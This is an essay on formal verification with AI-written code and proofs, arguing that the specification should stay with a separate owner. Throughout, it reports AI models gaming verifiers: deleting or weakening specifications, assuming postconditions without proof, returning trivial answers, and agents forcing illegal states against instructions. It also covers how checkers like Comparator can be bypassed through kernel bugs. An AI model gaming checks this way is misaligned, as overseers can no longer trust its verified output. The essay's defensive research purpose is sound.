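# Separating who writes the specification from the AI that writes the code and proof

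## Specifications, implementations and machine-checked proofs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program meets its specification, a statement in formal logic of what the program must do. The code meant to satisfy the specification is called the implementation. Testing runs the implementation on a few chosen inputs, so a program that passes may still fail on an untested one, whereas a proof covers every input that the specification allows.

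For decades people wrote specifications, code and proofs by hand, and few projects could afford it. According to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), the seL4 operating-system kernel had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Language models now write both code and proofs, and Kleppmann expects them to make verification cheap enough for ordinary software. But an AI system that also writes the specification can get a valid proof by weakening the specification. One response is to have a person, a team or an independent system write the specification and let the AI write the code and proof.

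### Preconditions and postconditions

The usual form of a specification goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), where P{Q}R means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. The precondition P is what the program may assume about its input, and the postcondition R is what it must guarantee about its output, given an allowed input. R has to hold only if the program stops, so an endless loop satisfies any postcondition. Later tools usually also prove that the program terminates.

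Dafny is one of them. It is a programming language with a built-in verifier, a program that checks mechanically whether an implementation and its proof satisfy a specification. Here, in Dafny, is a method that finds the maximum of a non-empty list of integers:

```
method Maximum(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |xs| ==> xs[k] <= m
  ensures m in xs
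{
  var n := 0;
  m := xs[n];
  while n < |xs|
    invariant 0 <= n <= |xs|
    invariant m in xs
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> xs[k] <= m
  {
    if xs[n] > m { m := xs[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list has at least one element (the bars denote length). The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition that the result is at least as large as every element of the list and is one of those elements. Everything between the outer braces, except the three `invariant` lines, is the implementation. The code goes through the list, counting positions from zero, and keeps the largest value seen so far.

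The method follows Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a copy of a file from Dafny's own test suite. That file also contains a lemma, a small auxiliary theorem, showing that the two clauses fix a single answer. Suppose two numbers both satisfy them. Each is an element of the list and each is at least every element, so each is at least the other, and they are equal. The specification therefore leaves the implementer no freedom about the result and complete freedom about the method: sorting the list and taking the last entry would do just as well. (A comment at the top of the file calls the two clauses preconditions, which is a slip. Dafny ignores comments, so the slip has no effect on the proof, and the proof is no help in finding it.)

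The example is small, though no smaller than much of what researchers test on. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median specification in DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, has one precondition and two postconditions, the same as this example. In SWE-Proof, a benchmark that models real changes to widely used Python projects, the median specification has four preconditions and eight postconditions and runs to 117 lines.

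### What the verifier must establish

The `invariant` lines are proof annotations. They add nothing to the specification and the compiler discards them, but the verifier needs them to prove that the code meets the specification. Other kinds include intermediate assertions, appeals to lemmas, and measures that show a loop must end.

Loops need annotations because the verifier cannot know in advance how many times a loop will run. A loop invariant is a statement that is true when execution reaches the loop and true again after every pass. Hoare's rule for loops shows why this is enough:

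if P ∧ B {S} P, then P {while B do S} ¬B ∧ P

Suppose that one pass of the loop body S always leaves the invariant P true if P and the loop condition B were both true at the start. Then the whole loop, if started with P true, ends with P true and B false, however many passes it makes.

From the annotated program the verifier derives proof obligations, each of them one logical claim that it must prove before it accepts the program. For `Maximum` they come to this:

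- Reading the first element is safe, because the precondition rules out an empty list. Reads inside the loop are safe because n is always a valid position there.
- The invariants hold at the start. The value m is the first element, so it is in the list, and there are no earlier elements for it to fall short of.
- One pass preserves them. If the next element is no larger than m, then m stays put and is at least one more element than before. If the next element is larger, m takes its value, which is in the list and exceeds the old m, which was itself at least every earlier element.
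- The postcondition follows on exit. The loop condition has failed, so n is not below the length, and the invariant keeps n from going above it. So "every element before position n" now means the whole list.
- The loop ends, because the distance from n to the length shrinks by one each pass and cannot fall below zero.

The verifier works with formulas and not with sentences like these. The case in which m changes becomes:

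0 ≤ n < |xs| ∧ xs[n] > m ∧ (∀k. 0 ≤ k < n → xs[k] ≤ m) → (∀k. 0 ≤ k < n+1 → xs[k] ≤ xs[n])

This contains only arithmetic and logic, with no program left in it, so the work can be handed to a general-purpose prover.

Ma and colleagues sort obligations into five kinds: postconditions, loop invariants, termination, safety (such as array bounds), and preconditions at each point where one method calls another. `Maximum` calls no other methods, so it has no obligations of the last kind, but any program that calls it must be proved to pass a non-empty list. The caller may rely only on the two `ensures` clauses. According to the Dafny project's introductory guide, the verifier ignores the body of every method except the one it is checking. A caller's proof therefore depends on the specification of `Maximum`, and someone could replace the loop with a faster algorithm without invalidating that proof.

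A rejection is less informative than an acceptance. It may mean that the code violates the specification, or only that the tool could not find the proof, and according to the guide, it can be difficult to tell which. For example, Dafny will reject `Maximum` if the third invariant is deleted, although the code is still correct.

### Automatic solvers and proof assistants

Dafny, Verus (for the language Rust) and SPARK (for a subset of Ada) send their proof obligations to automatic solvers, usually SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which determine whether formulas about integers, arrays and similar objects can be true. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) describes how this works in Dafny. The verifier translates the program into an intermediate language, Boogie, whose tools generate the formulas, and a solver such as Z3 checks them.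 A separate compiler turns the program into C# or another ordinary language so that it can run. The programmer writes the specification and the annotations and never sees most of the proof.

In proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, the specification is typically a theorem about the program, and the user writes a proof of it with help from automation such as Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which searches for proofs. Every step must pass the kernel, a small piece of code that checks it against the rules of the underlying logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. The search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated because only the checker has to be trusted. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel also rejects invalid proofs from language models, which is why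 Kleppmann thinks writing proof scripts is among the best uses for such models. It doesn't matter much if a model hallucinates, since it only has to try again when a proof is rejected.

Choosing between the two involves a trade-off. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, found that AI models performed best in Dafny. It describes Lean as less automated but as offering a significantly higher standard of assurance. The assurance is higher because Lean's users have to take less on trust.

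### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to establish what it is meant to. For a Dafny program, that includes the translation into Boogie, the generation of the formulas, the solver, the compiler and any later toolchain. Nezamabadi and colleagues note that nobody has proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that past work found soundness bugs in both. A soundness bug in a verifier is serious because it can let a false claim through. They then built a formula generator and a compiler in the proof assistant HOL4, proved both correct, and compiled 18 example programs to machine code. The trusted base can therefore shrink, though their work so far covers only a subset of Dafny.

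Programmers can also add to what must be trusted without proof. In Verus, they can write an `assume` statement or mark a function so that Verus accepts its specification without checking it. Correctness then depends on the assumption as much as on the proof, as Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* warns. Industrial users may keep a record of such assumptions. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* goes through the published assumptions of SPARK's verifier one fragment at a time and links each to a step in the development process meant to make it true.

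Lean's trusted base is smaller but not empty. Kleppmann calls it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a proof checker. The Lean reference manual is more guarded, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", it recommends building the proof in a sandbox, re-checking it outside with Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both, and comparing the proved theorem with a copy of the statement that someone wrote in a trusted environment. This still assumes that the logic is sound, that the sandbox and comparison tool work, that no single bug affects all the checkers used, and that the trusted copy of the statement is free of human error. Using more checkers reduces the risk from bugs in them but doesn't catch errors in the statement.

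### Why a proof is silent about intentions

The specification belongs to the trusted base because the verifier cannot check it against what anyone wanted the program to do. The verifier receives only a specification, an implementation and some annotations. Hoare wrote that his techniques could prove that a program accomplishes its user's intentions, provided that someone can describe those intentions rigorously. The Dafny guide includes the same condition in its statement that the proof shows the code matches the annotations "(assuming they are correct, of course!)".

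*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a program as the set of input-output pairs it can produce, and a specification as the set of pairs it permits. Verification establishes that the program's set lies inside the specification's set, but does not measure how much else the specification permits. Without the clause requiring the result to be one of the elements, the specification of `Maximum` would permit 100 as the maximum of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and the correct code above would still verify.

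A specification is faithful if it matches exactly what its owner intended. It is weak if it accepts an implementation that its owner would reject. A reader cannot judge either property from the formula alone. For example, the precondition of `Maximum` excludes the empty list. The maximum method that Huang and colleagues use as their example returns −1 for an empty array, and someone who wanted that behaviour would find the precondition here too restrictive. Someone who regards −1 as dangerous, because it could be mistaken for a real element, would want to keep the precondition, and both people could have valid proofs for their own specifications.

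This is why proof has not made testing redundant. HAMR is a toolchain that generates Verus specifications from a separate contract language. Its documentation, *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts*, explains that Verus proves that the code satisfies the contract, while testing checks the contract itself and the trusted base.

### Four roles

Producing a verified program involves four roles. The specification owner has sole authority to write and change the specification. The implementer writes the code, and the proof writer supplies the annotations or the proof. The checker runs the verifier and accepts or rejects the result. The verifier is a program, but someone has to run it on the right specification, with the trusted base intact.

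People and AI systems can share these roles in many ways. In the arrangements below, a mechanical verifier does the checking. "Supplied" means the material exists before the AI system starts work.

| Arrangement | Specification | Implementation | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification by hand, as for seL4 | people | people | people |
| Annotation repair (Ma and colleagues) | supplied | supplied | AI |
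| Code generation (Ma and colleagues) | supplied | AI | AI, with a second model as proof specialist |
| The workflow that Kleppmann predicts | people, perhaps with AI help | AI | AI |
| Specification synthesis (Huang and colleagues) | AI | supplied | AI |
| One AI system for everything | AI | AI | AI |

Letting the same AI write both the code and the proof is fairly harmless, because the verifier will catch a mismatch between them. Ma and colleagues use a separate proof specialist because base models are far weaker at proofs than at code. Their system verified 93.5% of held-out DafnyBench code-generation tasks with the specialist's help and 88.7% without it.

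If the AI system that writes the code also writes the specification, the verifier has nothing to compare the specification with. Specification synthesis has a milder form of this problem. The code comes first and the AI system describes it, so if the code has a bug, even a perfectly accurate specification records the bug as required behaviour. Huang and colleagues note that their measures of accuracy are relative to the program and do not recover an intention that the code lacks. Kleppmann expects AI to help with specifications too, by translating between formal and ordinary language, and he considers the risk of losing something in translation manageable. That may be right when someone who knows what they wanted reads the result, but it is much less clear when the AI system doing the translation also has to satisfy the specification it writes.

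## The argument against letting one system write both the target and the proof

The case for taking the specification away from the system that writes the code and proof has four premises:

1. The verifier's verdict is relative to the specification.
2. A system selected for getting its work accepted will tend to change whatever is cheapest to change.
3. Weakening the specification is often cheaper than finding a proof.
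4. People have trouble noticing the change.

If all four premises are true, that system should not be able to write or change the specification. Hardly anyone disputes the first, since a verifier has no access to what the owner wanted. The other three need evidence because they are claims about how AI systems and their users behave. They also cover only some of the ways a valid proof can mislead.

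### Four failures

Take the `Maximum` method again, whose first postcondition makes the result at least as large as every element and whose second makes it one of the elements. Suppose an AI system cannot find the loop invariants, so it deletes the first postcondition and submits this:

```
method Maximum(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures m in xs
{
  m := xs[0];
}
```

Dafny accepts it. The loop and its three invariants are gone, and the method returns 3 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. The proof is sound, but it is for an easier problem than the one the owner posed. Tightening the precondition until the method only has to handle trivial lists has the same effect.

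A system can leave both postconditions exactly as the owner wrote them and still avoid proving them. Dafny, like Verus, accepts unproved assumptions, so if the system assumes a postcondition, the verifier has nothing left to check for it.

Now suppose that the owner forgot the first postcondition. The AI system can submit the same code without altering the specification, which is exploiting a gap in a given specification. The file is identical to the one in which the AI system deleted the clause, so neither the verifier nor a reader who sees only the final version can tell the two cases apart. Gaps aren't always mistakes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, point out that a linear scan through a sorted array is much easier to verify than a binary search. If the specification asks for an element's position and doesn't mention speed, the linear scan meets it.

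The last failure is misreading the intent in good faith. An owner asks in English for the biggest move in a list of daily price changes, and the AI system writes `Maximum` with its full specification. For 3, −8, 5 the method returns 5, but the owner meant −8, the largest change in either direction. The specification is precise and the proof is complete, but both address a different request from the one the owner made.

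Separation prevents the first failure, as long as whoever runs the verifier uses the owner's copy of the specification. It doesn't prevent assumed answers, which require a separate ban on unproved assumptions, or gaps, which the AI system can exploit without changing the specification. Whether it catches misreadings depends on who writes the specification. If the owner writes it, an implementer who takes "biggest" to ignore falls in price will write code that fails to verify, which exposes the misunderstanding. If a separate AI system mistranslates the owner's sentence, the specification will be wrong no matter who writes the code.

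### Why selection favours weak specifications

"Selected" in the second premise covers more than training. Suppose a developer keeps asking a model for new attempts until the verifier accepts one. On a hard task, let a fraction h of the attempts contain an honest proof and a fraction w pass because they weaken the specification. The share of accepted work with a weakened specification is then

w / (w + h)

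Suppose, for illustration, that a model proves the original specification in 2% of attempts (h) and passes by weakening the specification in another 4% (w). Two-thirds of what the developer accepts then has a weakened specification, even if the model never intends to deceive. If a more capable model raises h to 40% and w stays the same, that share falls to 9%. The problem should therefore be worst on the hardest tasks, where h is close to zero and nearly everything that passes is suspect.

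Training strengthens the effect. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model to write verified Dafny programs by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt gets a score that depends on how its reward r compares with the group's:

 = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If seven of eight attempts fail and earn 0, while the eighth passes by weakening the specification and earns 1, then μ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33. The eighth attempt therefore scores about +2.6 and the other seven about −0.4 each. One of those seven may be an honest proof that was a single step short, and training discourages it as much as a program that doesn't compile.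 This example is plausible because Ma and colleagues observe that nearly every attempt fails when a base model has to write both code and proof. Their reward ranks an honest partial proof above a submission that verifies only because it weakened the specification.

Researchers have observed this in models that could write the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write Dafny specifications for existing code, and rewarded it when the specification compiled and the verifier could prove that the code met it. The model learned to write weak specifications that the code satisfied trivially. This is a very direct example, because the same model wrote the specification and was rewarded when the code met it.

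*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) used fine-tuned models to generate millions of Verus programs with proofs, and describes the tricks its filters had to catch. The most common was altering the specification in the input. The models also often added unproved assumptions, or wrote loops that never ended, which Verus accepted until its developers made it require proof of termination. Smaller models were especially prone to these tricks, and without the filters the trained model would have used them more and more. The ranking supports the third premise, since the models could have used any of these tricks and most often changed the specification. However, the ranking doesn't include percentages, so it doesn't show how often the models used a trick instead of making an honest attempt.

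A weak specification can also affect later work if a system reuses its own output as examples. *AlphaVerus* (2024) translated Dafny programs into Verus over several rounds, using successful translations as examples for later ones. Critique models screened out translations that verified for the wrong reasons. When the researchers removed these models as an experiment, bad solutions, including trivial specifications, multiplied from round to round.

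Some got through despite the screening. In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to test a proof-repair tool on the resulting dataset, but found that many of its tasks had tautological preconditions and postconditions. A postcondition is tautological if no result could violate it, as when a clause requires m to equal itself. They had a language model judge each task five times with slightly different prompts, took the majority vote, and were left with 67 tasks.

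Yang and colleagues interpret the tautologies as signs of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task it was meant to encourage. That is plausible, given what happened when the critique models were missing, but the dataset alone isn't enough to confirm it, because a translator that failed to understand a postcondition might also write an empty one. Yang and colleagues say only that "many" tasks had the fault, so its frequency is unclear. The cause hardly matters to users of the dataset, because a proof tool that scores well on such tasks has proved nothing of interest.

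### When a weakened specification is hard to notice

The fourth premise depends on whether there is an original specification to compare with. The filters in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* caught altered specifications by fingerprinting each function's specification before and after the model's work and rejecting any mismatch. An ordinary file comparison would catch most of the same changes. So when an AI system edits a specification that somebody else wrote and kept a copy of, the fourth premise is false, and separation is easy to enforce. The premise is much more convincing when the AI system wrote the specification from scratch, because the only thing to compare it with is what the owner wanted.

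*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) works in that second setting. Specula is a system of AI agents that read the code of existing distributed and concurrent software and model its behaviour in TLA+, a language for describing such systems. The agents also write invariants, which in TLA+ are properties that must hold in every state the model can reach. (TLA+ users call the model and invariants together a specification.) To check the model against the code, Specula records real executions and tests whether the model permits them.

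A model that allows everything will pass this test, because it permits every recording. Cheng and colleagues report that agents rewarded for passing it can weaken the invariants or manipulate the model just to match the recordings, which is "often subtle and hard to catch". They say this was less of a problem in the past, because human experts would not repair a model that way. The test was therefore adequate for human experts but not for agents rewarded for passing it. They are reporting from experience, though, and give no measured rate.

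The worked example gives some idea of what "subtle" means. Kudu-Raft is an implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log in agreement across several servers. To make its model reproduce a recorded execution, one of the agents changed the model so that a server receiving new entries always overwrites the end of its log. The model then reproduced the execution, but it also let a delayed message erase an entry that the server had already committed, which Raft forbids. The correct repair overwrites only when the entries conflict, so the error was one missing condition. A second check exposed it by searching the model's reachable states for any in which two servers disagree about committed entries. The agent distorted the model and left the invariant alone, so the example supports the claim about subtlety better than the claim about weakened invariants.

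Weakening a specification is sometimes legitimate, which makes reward hacking even harder to detect. Textbook Raft requires committed entries to be in durable storage. MongoDB's developers deliberately gave up that guarantee to reduce delays, so their database can report an entry as committed once a majority of servers hold it in memory. Specula derived a weaker invariant from the revision history, and this invariant is correct for MongoDB. A reviewer who knew Raft but not that history could easily have mistaken the weaker invariant for reward hacking.

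### When the model cannot change the specification

Tan's study of Dafny is the most useful evidence on what separation achieves, because the model in it gained nothing by altering the specification. He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 618 exercises from Vericoding, a benchmark of verified-programming tasks, and held back another 265 for validation. Each exercise had a problem in English, a formal specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and an empty method for the model to fill in.

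An attempt scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Before assigning a score, the reward program compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and looked for statements that bypass verification. An attempt that failed either check scored 0. Over the run, which made about 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average reward on the validation exercises rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Allowing for partial credit, at least 53% of the attempts at the peak must have verified.

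Tan then read the model's answers to five validation exercises, which the training run had logged at every checkpoint. The answers had become short and repetitive. In an exercise about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned zero. In another, about the remaining area of a farm, the postcondition required the result to equal a helper function's output, and the model's program only called that function. Tan calls both specification hacking.

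Returning zero is the worse of the two cases because it does not solve the cowbell problem. Calling the helper function does give the right area, provided that the helper is correct, and that would satisfy an owner who wanted working software. It fails only as a training exercise, because the model learned nothing about writing algorithms. The first case therefore matters much more to anyone worried about what verified code will do in use.

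Five exercises can't show how much of the 0.581 came from hacking, and Tan presents the inspection as a diagnosis, not a survey. Afterwards he had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in Vericoding for faithfulness, difficulty, and how much of the answer the specification gave away, and he kept 1,149. A new run on the filtered tasks peaked at a reward of 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The gap between 0.581 and 0.247 doesn't measure the share due to hacking, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new set drew on other sources. A later run used a larger model, which could revise its work up to three times in response to the verifier's messages, and raised the share of tasks verified from 9.7% to 31.1%. So training still helped after the worst specifications were removed, though a smaller share of attempts verified than at the first run's peak.

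The cowbell answer, a program that returns zero, passes every check that separation can provide. It meets all three of Tan's conditions for a "strict success": it verifies, preserves the specification and uses no forbidden constructs. The model could not change the specification, but it was still under pressure to find easy passes, and that pressure shifted to weaknesses already in the specification.

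Other work suggests that this is general. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) mathematically analyzes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training Tan used, when the verifier is fixed but imperfect. It derives conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls, and concludes that controlling reward hacking requires information about correctness beyond what the verifier supplies. One way to get this information is to audit some answers and use the results to adjust the training. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning tasks, where models satisfied the checker's criterion without doing the reasoning the tasks were meant to require. The four premises therefore support keeping the specification fixed, but it also has to be a good specification.

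### Objections

Programmers often learn what they want by trying to build it, so a rule that keeps the implementer from working on the specification could preserve early mistakes. Part of this worry is about separating code from proof, but the same AI would still write both. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that a program and its proof should be developed "hand in hand", and Li and colleagues built an AI workflow on that idea.

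Their running example is also the maximum of a non-empty list. A recursive version has a proof that follows the postcondition case by case. A version that runs through the list with an accumulator is shorter, but its proof needs a more general lemma about arbitrary starting values. If the AI system commits to the code first, this difficulty shows up only when the proof fails. Across three benchmarks and four models, planning code and proof jointly solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the stronger of two baselines. The workflow always started from a given specification.

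The rest of the objection is stronger, and Specula is the best evidence for it. Its agents revised their invariants in 36 of the 48 systems that Cheng and colleagues checked. For example, in SONiC, an operating system for network switches, the agents first wrote that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. Model checking found legitimate exceptions, such as when one gateway hands over to the other, and the agents needed four revisions to get the invariant right. A strict ban on revising it would have left a false invariant in place.

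The agents could revise an invariant only if they cited evidence from the code, its comments or its history, and Specula had to reproduce each suspected bug in the real software. Across the 14 systems checked with the latest version, it reproduced all 136 bugs it reported, two of which had no serious consequences. So a single system can write and revise its own target and still produce good results. But here the running software provided a test that the agents were not supposed to tamper with, and a program that hasn't been written yet can't provide one.

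Even that safeguard depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction stage, and in six cases the agents violated their instructions by putting the software into an illegal state to force a reproduction. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, Cheng and colleagues saw no such violations. These results are a reason to read the second premise as a tendency rather than a law, and not to rely on instructions alone.

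The argument requires control over who can change the specification, but an implementer who finds that a clause is wrong can still propose a change and leave the decision to the owner. Specula's median run took 3.69 hours from start to finish with no person involved, and requiring an owner to rule on every revision would slow that down considerably. The delay probably isn't worth it for a bug-finding tool that reproduces its findings, but it probably is for new code whose proof is the main reason to trust it.

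Another option is to let the same system write the specification but improve its reward. After its model learned to write weak specifications, *Re:Form* introduced a reward based on whether one specification logically implies another. Huang and colleagues went further by rewarding specifications for rejecting wrong behaviour, which produced more complete specifications than the earlier reward at all four model sizes they tried. Both rewards help, but each relies on a standard that the model being trained doesn't control, either a reference specification or the behaviour of existing code. Where such a standard exists, a better reward can provide much of the benefit of a separate specification owner, but for a new program somebody still has to supply the standard.

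People who own specifications make mistakes too. Tan mentions that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a result in advanced mathematics, a team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean. Even the human-written specifications that researchers use as references contain errors. It may therefore seem odd to put people in charge of the specification.

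But an owner's mistakes, unlike an optimiser's, have no particular tendency to make the proof easier. Some ask for too much, and then the proof fails and somebody investigates. For instance, if the owner of `Maximum` forgets to exclude the empty list, no program can meet the specification, because the result would have to be an element of a list that has none. A system selected for acceptance is left with only the mistakes that pass. This answers the objection about writing the specification, but it is less reassuring about the code, because selection on the code is likely to find a gap the owner has left, as it did with the cowbells.

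The final objection is that a misreading can happen without an optimiser. This is true, and the second and third premises don't cover a system that was trying to do what its owner asked. In this case, separation adds a second reading of the request. If one system misreads "biggest" and derives both the specification and the code from that reading, the two will agree and the proof will go through. A second reader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Yang and colleagues warn that users may confuse passing the verifier with correct intent, and they recommend human review where the stakes are high. That review will catch a misreading only if the reviewer compares the specification with what the owner wanted, since comparing it with the code repeats what the verifier has already done.

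## Keeping the specification fixed while AI writes the rest

Telling the AI system not to change the specification works only if the system obeys, and Specula's agents sometimes broke their instructions. The specification's owner gets firmer control by keeping a copy that the system cannot write to and checking every submission against that copy. The system can still edit the specification in its own files, but those edits don't help a submission pass.

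The checker has to compare the wording of the two copies and also every definition that the specification uses, directly or through other definitions. Otherwise, if a postcondition requires the output to be `Sorted` and `Sorted` is defined separately, an implementer could leave the postcondition untouched and redefine `Sorted` so that every list qualifies.

### How Comparator checks a Lean proof

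*Comparator* does this for Lean. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), which develops Lean, built it to judge proofs by language models in the AIMO series of mathematics competitions. The owner writes a challenge file, which states a theorem and has the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. The implementer sends back a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. A challenge for `Maximum` could look like this:

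```
def maximum (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) : Int := sorry

theorem maximum_spec (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) :
    (∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ maximum xs h) ∧ maximum xs h ∈ xs := sorry
```

The condition `h` is the precondition that the list is not empty, and the theorem contains the two postconditions. The AI system has to replace the first `sorry` with a program and the second with a proof. The owner also writes a short configuration file that names the theorem and the missing definition, and lists the axioms that the proof may use. These are normally Lean's three standard ones. Comparator then works in five steps:

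1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox, which restricts what the compilation can write to, and exports the result to a plain format.
2. It does the same with the solution. The sandbox is needed because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code. The export is needed because a compiled Lean file contains memory pointers, and a malicious file could use them to attack any program that loads it.
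3. It compares the theorem's statement in the two exports, along with every definition that the statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof depends on no axiom outside the owner's list. A leftover `sorry` fails here, because Lean treats it as an axiom.
5. It replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel.

Comparator's developer, Henrik Böving, summed up its design in *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion that Jason Rute opened in 2025. He said that it trusts the challenge and assumes that the solution is "arbitrarily evil". The comparison in the third step is syntactic, so a solution that rewords the theorem fails even if the new wording is logically equivalent. This strict rule means that nobody has to judge whether a rewording is harmless.

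Comparator's core logic took only 176 lines of code at the time. Most of the running time went into the protective steps, and checking one recent proof took about 20 seconds on a single processor core. That is fast enough for a final verdict but slow for training, where a model may need thousands of verdicts. Böving was reluctant to add a faster mode because he wanted a pass from Comparator to have only one meaning. Rute replied that without a fast tool, developers will unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's front end. Both worries are reasonable, and another participant suggested addressing them by giving any fast version a different name.

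Definitions left for the solution to fill in need extra care. In an example from Comparator's documentation, the owner asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and leaves a definition blank for the answer. A solution can define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and trivially prove that the two are equivalent. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the solution fills in a definition. `maximum` is safer because its two postconditions allow only one answer. Even so, Lean permits definitions that establish that a value exists without giving a way to calculate it, and Comparator's listed checks don't rule these out. An owner who wants working software should also check that the program runs.

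*SafeVerify* is an older and simpler tool with the same two-file design. It compares compiled files, replays the submission's own declarations through the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms. By default it doesn't recheck imported files. It also has no sandbox, so its documentation suggests compiling submissions in one first. SafeVerify treats a finished function in the target file as unfinished if it calls an unfinished one, so the submission can rewrite both, which an owner might not expect.

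### What Comparator takes on trust

Comparator's guarantee requires the owner to control the challenge file, everything it imports and the build settings. A three-line challenge that imports an AI-written library of definitions doesn't meet this condition, even if the owner reads those three lines carefully. The guarantee also requires that nobody has compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, because code that runs during compilation could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must work, the kernel must be correct, and the user must not run Comparator from a privileged account.

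The last assumption failed in the summer of 2026. The Lean developers' account, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, starts on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. It contained no `sorry` and passed because of a gap in how the kernel handled certain data type definitions. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

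Every statement follows from False, so someone who can prove False can prove that any program meets any specification. According to the release notes for the repaired version, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference, the bug was exploitable even through Comparator. Keeping the specification fixed does not protect against this kind of failure, because the solution can match the challenge word for word and still exploit the bug.

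Comparator's precautions had worked against a different kernel bug six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, explains that exploiting that bug required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents. The Collatz bug could be exploited through the proof itself, without such access.

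Comparator can also run nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, if the owner switches this on. nanoda did not have the Collatz bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated nanoda bug that its developers have since fixed. A second kernel therefore protects very well against accidents, because a proof written in good faith is very unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs at once, but it protects less well against a system that searches for anything both kernels will accept.

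### Penalising altered specifications in training

Comparator only accepts or rejects, but training works better with a graded score. Ma and colleagues designed one that gives credit for partial proofs without rewarding changes to the specification. Their integrity audit extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires an exact match with the original, so it catches added clauses as well as missing ones. It also looks for constructs that make the verifier accept an obligation without proof. The model can run the audit on its own work before submitting.

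The score starts from the share of proof obligations that the program meets. For each kind of obligation c, let N_c be the number that the task requires and e_c the number of failures that the verifier reports. Then

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

where both sums cover only the kinds that the task requires. When the model writes code and proof together, postconditions have weight 1.0, preconditions at calls and safety 0.5 each, and loop invariants and termination 0.25 each. When it only repairs annotations, loop invariants have weight 1.0, postconditions 0.5 and the rest 0.25.

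The environment fixes the counts N_c before the model starts. Otherwise, the model could raise its score by adding easy obligations, such as a loop invariant that is always true. For annotation repair, the counts also include hidden probes, which are facts from a reference proof that the model never sees. The environment inserts each probe into the submission, and the verifier checks whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove it.

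The full score is

s = Ω − 1 × [specification altered] − 3 × [proof check failed] + 2 × [verified and audit passed]

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. (In the formula as Ma and colleagues print it, the bonus depends only on verification and the proof check. Read literally, that would let a verified program with an altered specification score 2. Their text explains that the audit withholds the bonus in that case too, and the ranges they give fit only this reading.)

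| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, specification altered | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Obligation assumed without proof | −2 or lower |

Suppose the earlier `Maximum` task requires two postconditions and two safety obligations. One attempt leaves the specification unchanged and proves both safety obligations but only one postcondition, because it can't prove that the result is at least as large as every element. Its Ω and its score are both (1.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. A second attempt deletes the difficult postcondition and verifies. It has no failures, so its Ω is 1, but it loses a point for altering the specification and gets no bonus, so it scores 0.

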